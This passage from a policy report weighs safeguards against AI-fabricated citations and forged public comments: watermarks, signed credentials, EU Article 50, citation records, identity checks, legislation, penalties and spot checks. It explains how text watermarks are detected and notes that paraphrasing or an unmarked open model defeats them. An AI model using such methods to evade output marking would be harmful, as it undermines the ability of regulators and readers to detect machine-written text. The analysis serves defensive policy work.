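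3. To test a text later, a detector with the same key recreates each division and counts the green tokens.

About half the tokens in unmarked text should be green. The chance that an unmarked 200-token passage has at least 140 green tokens is less than one in 100 million. The chance that an unmarked 50-token passage has at least 35, the same share, is about one in 300, so a detector that flagged such passages would wrongly accuse about 33 of every 10,000 people who wrote their own comments of that length.

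The watermark survives copying and pasting, but rewording the text weakens it. If a paraphrase removes four-fifths of the excess green tokens, the 200-token passage has about 108 green tokens in total, and one in seven unmarked passages would score at least as high. A campaigner can also run an open model on their own computer without the watermark.

Reference lists are hard to watermark because the title of a genuine article has only one correct wording. The software can't favour the green tokens that make up the watermark without misquoting the title.

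### Signed credentials

C2PA is a technical standard for *content credentials*, which are signed records attached to a file. A credential for a PDF works like this:

1. The program that creates the file writes a record of what it did and when.
2. It adds a hash to the record. This is a short code computed from the file, and any change to the file produces a different code.
3. It signs the record with a private key and attaches a certificate showing whose key it is.
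4. The reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature and the certificate.

If a file's credential matches its contents, the file came from the holder of the key and nobody has altered it since. But the credential is lost when someone copies the text into an email or a web form. A missing credential proves little, because most genuine documents don't have one either.

A valid credential doesn't show that a report's contents are true. If KPMG had signed its report on AI agents, which contained false case studies, the credential would have correctly confirmed that KPMG issued it. Credentials are more useful against reports forged in KPMG's name.

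### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the systems' output, including text, in a machine-readable form and to give people a way to detect the mark. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that the deadline passed while the EU was still writing a common technical standard for the marks.

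Companies can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Signatories must watermark text unless it is shorter than 200 tokens, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). That is roughly 150 words, so many consultation comments would be exempt. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* adds that the code accepts a watermark as the only marking for free-form text but acknowledges that it may be less reliable in shorter passages. Meta has agreed to sign, though Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, justified the decision by citing the growing realism of AI-generated media, a problem that does not apply to text.

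Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines, providers have to mark summaries and substantial rewrites but not grammar corrections, light polishing or translations. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also label it visibly, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The review must include fact-checking, and a spell-check or a check by another AI system is not enough.

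This exemption is the part of Article 50 most relevant to invented evidence, because it gives an organisation that wants to avoid the label a reason to check its facts. But it has large gaps. The guidelines treat professional correspondence as unpublished and exclude a consultant's compliance advice to a client from the duty. A lobbyist's letter to a minister could therefore arrive unlabelled, and perhaps so could a commissioned report that the ministry has not yet published. An organisation could also falsely claim to have carried out a review.

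The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. EU agencies, such as ENISA, can be fined up to €750,000. The European Commission (2026) said in a covering notice that the guidelines would apply only after they were formally adopted in every EU language, though the duties in the Act don't depend on the guidelines. It is too early to say whether Article 50 has changed what anyone publishes.

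### Links, quotations and a named reader

Since a mark on the text can't show whether a study exists, it makes more sense to record where each claim came from. Suppose the leaf-blower group had to complete a short record for every study it cites. For the hearing-loss study, it would give:

- the claim, that leaf blowers deafen children;
- the article's DOI and an archived copy of the web page;
- the passage that supports the claim, word for word, with a page number;
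- a link to the data, if the researchers published them;
- the name of the member who read the article.

A DOI shows that some article exists, but a model can attach a real DOI to an invented title, so someone has to check that they match. An archived copy shows what a page contained on a given date, and would have settled whether the 21 dead links in the US report on children's health once led to real pages. But a campaigner could put a false study on their own website and archive that. Published data let a sceptic repeat the analysis, although a dishonest researcher can invent data too, and few committees have staff who would notice.

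The quotation is probably the most useful item. A clerk can search an article for an exact sentence in seconds, but checking whether the whole article supports a claim can take half an hour. Software also does better with quotations. In the court-filing test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 caught a larger share of the altered quotations than of the misrepresented cases. In the leaf-blower example, an accurate quotation would probably mention adult factory workers, which would expose the problem immediately.

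If quotations cut the time needed to check each claim from half an hour to five minutes, one person could check 247 submissions with 30 references each in about 16 weeks instead of nearly two years. The check would be less thorough, because people can quote selectively. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the judge had to read the rest of a paragraph to discover that the lawyers had left out the part that hurt their case.

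Naming a reader for a cited article proves only that someone accepted responsibility for the citation. Jeff Hancock signed his statement in that case under penalty of perjury, and it still cited two articles that do not exist. But a named reader gives the committee someone to ask for a copy of the article, and makes it harder to blame an "editing tool" for a false citation.

Software can also prevent some fabrications before a document is finished. When Schmitz and colleagues used a language model to find surges in demand for public services, their program copied the web addresses of sources from the search tool's records instead of letting the model write them. A person then visited the pages to confirm the main figures.

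The evidence for this kind of safeguard is comparatively good. In Szeider's test, invented details disappeared when the model could query a bibliographic database directly. However, a model can still misdescribe a page that exists. In the PwC test of deep-research agents, nearly all the leading models' links worked, but many of the cited pages did not support the claims they were cited for.

### Checking who is commenting

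Identity checks target the forged and automated responses that distort consultations, but have little effect on false studies. ACUS recommended the mildest version in 2021. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) reports that ACUS advised US agencies to use CAPTCHAs and software that removes duplicates. ACUS also advised agencies to welcome mass comments submitted as one document with many signatures, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*.

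The advice isn't binding, and part of it is outdated. Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that CAPTCHAs no longer reliably identify humans. The sign-in page for Washington State's tax bill had a CAPTCHA but still collected forged names. Free Press welcomed ACUS's attempt to separate real comments from fake ones, but feared that the draft would still portray genuine mass comments as a disruption.

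A bill in Congress, H.R. 9643, would make some checks compulsory. Its sponsor, Clay Higgins, complained of identical comments from false profiles, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) would require agencies to do the following:

- verify, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human being submitted each electronic comment;
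- label comments that belong to a mass campaign, where they can reasonably identify them;
- adopt and publish a policy on computer-generated and mass comments.

The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would have let agencies publish one sample of a mass comment and state how many copies they received. The substitute bill dropped this option, so every comment stays on the public record, but readers must scroll through the copies.

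The committee approved an amended bill by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Republicans cast all the votes in favour and Democrats all those against, according to Legis1. The bill had gone no further by August.

H.R. 9643 would do little about forgery, because a human could still submit a comment under somebody else's name. The bill's label for mass comments covers "substantively identical" texts as well as exact copies, but agencies may struggle to recognise comments that a language model has reworded. The most useful provision may be a report on how common computer-generated comments are, since nobody has good figures on that. The report would be due within two years of the bill becoming law.

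California's governor signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026, after both houses passed it with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Like most California laws, it should take effect on 1 January. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), establishes that AI systems are not "persons" entitled to comment, request records or take part in meetings under seven state laws. It also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency, though the section containing this ban sets no penalty of its own.

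People may still use AI to prepare their own comments, provided they don't send far more than a person ordinarily would. According to a California State Assembly analysis, AI tools can be especially valuable to people with disabilities. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, opposed the bill (California Legislature, 2026). In the same document, the bill's author, Christopher Cabaldon, cites the 20,000 emails about gas heaters as a case of AI "swarming", although it is unclear whether AI wrote them.

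The uncertainty about those emails also shows a weakness in the law. A consultant who forges emails by hand, or with a simple mailing program, does not break the ban because no AI was used. A less publicised law, AB 1736, has no such loophole. It forbids organisations that employ lobbyists to create a false impression of public support or to use people's names without permission, according to the California State Assembly (2026). But it covers messages to state officials, so it may not protect a regional body like the Los Angeles air district.

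Agencies could also email every named sender and count only those who confirm. This would catch someone who used a stranger's real address without permission, but not someone who invented both the name and the address. It would also exclude genuine comments whose senders didn't reply. When the air district asked 172 people about their emails, only two confirmed them. At that rate, only about 230 comments from a campaign of 20,000 would count. People would probably respond more often if the request arrived seconds after they sent their comment.

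### Duties and penalties

Courts have the most experience holding people accountable for their sources. Florida's courts now require filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist. A California bill, SB 574, would set rules on how lawyers verify citations and correct AI errors, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. A signed certificate proves that the lawyer knew about the duty, which makes a breach easier to punish, but a careless lawyer can still sign without checking.

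It isn't clear that such rules have reduced cases. The quarterly counts in Charlotin's database fell during 2026, but Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools, and the latest counts will rise as more cases come to light. Earlier penalties did not stop the growth. The fines in *Mata v. Avianca* made news in June 2023, yet the database grew more than twelvefold in the year from May 2025. AI use was also growing, so the fines may still have prevented some cases. A fair test would compare the rate per 100,000 filings in Florida, before and after its rule, with the rate in a state without one.

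Governments can write similar duties into contracts. A clause like Newfoundland and Labrador's requires a supplier to disclose its use of AI. Disclosure alone is a weak safeguard, since Australia's employment department knew about some of Deloitte's AI use and still received false references.

Penalties such as Deloitte's partial refund work poorly when suppliers don't expect anyone to check. Suppose checking each reference takes half an hour, at A$200 an hour. Checking the 141 sources in Deloitte's A$439,000 report would then cost about A$14,000. If an unchecked report has only a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed A$280,000 before checking became cheaper than risking the penalty, leaving aside damage to the firm's reputation.

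Spot checks change this calculation. Fourteen of those 141 sources were missing from the corrected report. A department that looked up 20 sources at random would have had about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 14. At five minutes per source, the check would have taken less than two hours. With a 90% chance of exposure, a penalty of about A$16,000 would be enough.

Parliaments have penalties too, but rarely use them on careless members of the public. A 1988 resolution lets the Australian Senate hold witnesses in contempt for giving evidence they have no reasonable grounds to believe. This might cover someone who never checked a chatbot's claims, but punishing people who write to a committee would discourage others from doing so. If a submission's references can't be traced, the committee could instead return it and ask for a corrected one, since it already decides what to accept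 and publish.

arXiv, a large public archive of preprints, has tried restricting what people may submit. Since late 2025 its computer-science section has accepted position papers, which argue for a view, and literature reviews only after they have passed peer review. This may keep out some machine-written opinion, but peer reviewers seldom check references, and the rule also excludes honest policy papers from groups that don't publish in journals.

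In October 2026 arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month. Co-authors can get around the cap by taking turns to submit, and a paper within the limit can still cite invented studies.

### What barriers cost

Schmitz and colleagues compare two ways for governments to handle a surge of AI-assisted requests. Governments can add friction, such as fees, rate limits and identity checks, or increase their capacity with more staff, better forms and AI tools. Friction is quick to introduce and has worked in earlier surges. Governments added friction in 14 of the 84 cases in the dataset and introduced AI tools for jobs such as analysing comments in 21.

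All of this evidence concerns workload. Charging a fee doesn't make cited studies any more likely to be real. Rate limits also don't address longer or more complex requests, which featured in 90% of the cases. In some German social court cases, letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

Making it harder to comment also keeps out legitimate commenters. A $5 fee per comment would have added $100,000 to the cost of the gas-heater campaign. A large company could easily afford that, but the fee would deter many residents from writing. Schmitz and colleagues warn that barriers fall hardest on people who are poor or less comfortable with computers.

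Identity checks can distort a consultation even if they stop every forgery. Suppose 6,000 genuine respondents support a rule, 4,000 oppose it, and someone adds 5,000 forged objections. Support appears to be 40% when it is really 60%. An identity check removes all the forgeries, but it also puts off 10% of the supporters and 40% of the opponents, who are less likely to have the right documents. Support now appears to be 69%. This is closer to the truth, but officials may trust it more than they should because every respondent is verified.

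Some people also have good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee who wants to tell a regulator that an AI company hid a test result may not do so if the form asks for a passport. A database of who objected to which policy could leak, or a hostile government could obtain it. The US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, so a rule that shut out people without identity documents could face a legal challenge.

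Officials need to know who wrote a comment only when they are counting people. They can judge an anonymous argument by its evidence. A consultation could therefore accept comments from anyone, include only verified people in its totals, and check the sources behind any claim that might affect the decision. Better forms and more staff would help without excluding anyone. These improvements take longer to introduce, so Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments identify their most exposed services and plan digital identity systems before a surge.

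### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | What it proves | How people can evade it | Evidence that it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | A particular model probably wrote the text | Paraphrase it or use an unmarked model | Good for long, unaltered text; none for invented sources | Suspicion of honest AI users |
| Signed credential | Who issued a file, and that nobody has changed it | Copy the text out of the file | Good against tampering; none for invented sources | May identify the author |
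| Public AI label | The publisher admits using AI | Claim a human review | Too new to judge | Little, if the review is real |
| DOI, link or archived copy | A source exists | Cite a real source for a false claim | Good for invented links | A few minutes per reference |
| Quotation with page number | The source contains those words | Quote selectively | Promising but indirect | More work for authors |
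| Named reader | Someone accepts responsibility | Sign without reading | Weak; an oath failed in *Kohls v. Ellison* | May deter volunteers |
| Addresses copied by software | The search tool found a real page | Misdescribe the page | Good for invented addresses | Small |
| CAPTCHA | A human probably responded | Hire people or use capable AI | Poor; forged names got through in Washington State | Excludes some disabled users |
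| Identity check | A particular person responded | Steal an identity or recruit real people | Plausible for repeat responses; none for false studies | Access, anonymity and privacy |
| Label for mass comments | A comment belongs to a campaign | Reword each comment | Untested | May belittle genuine campaigns |
| Certification and penalties | The author knew the duty | Gamble on nobody checking | Court cases may be falling, cause unclear | Deters people without lawyers |
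| Random spot checks | The sampled references are real | Hide one fabrication in a long list | Strong in theory where errors cluster | A few hours of staff time |
| Fees and rate limits | Nothing about the evidence | Pay, or use several names | Reduced demand in earlier surges | Excludes poorer people |
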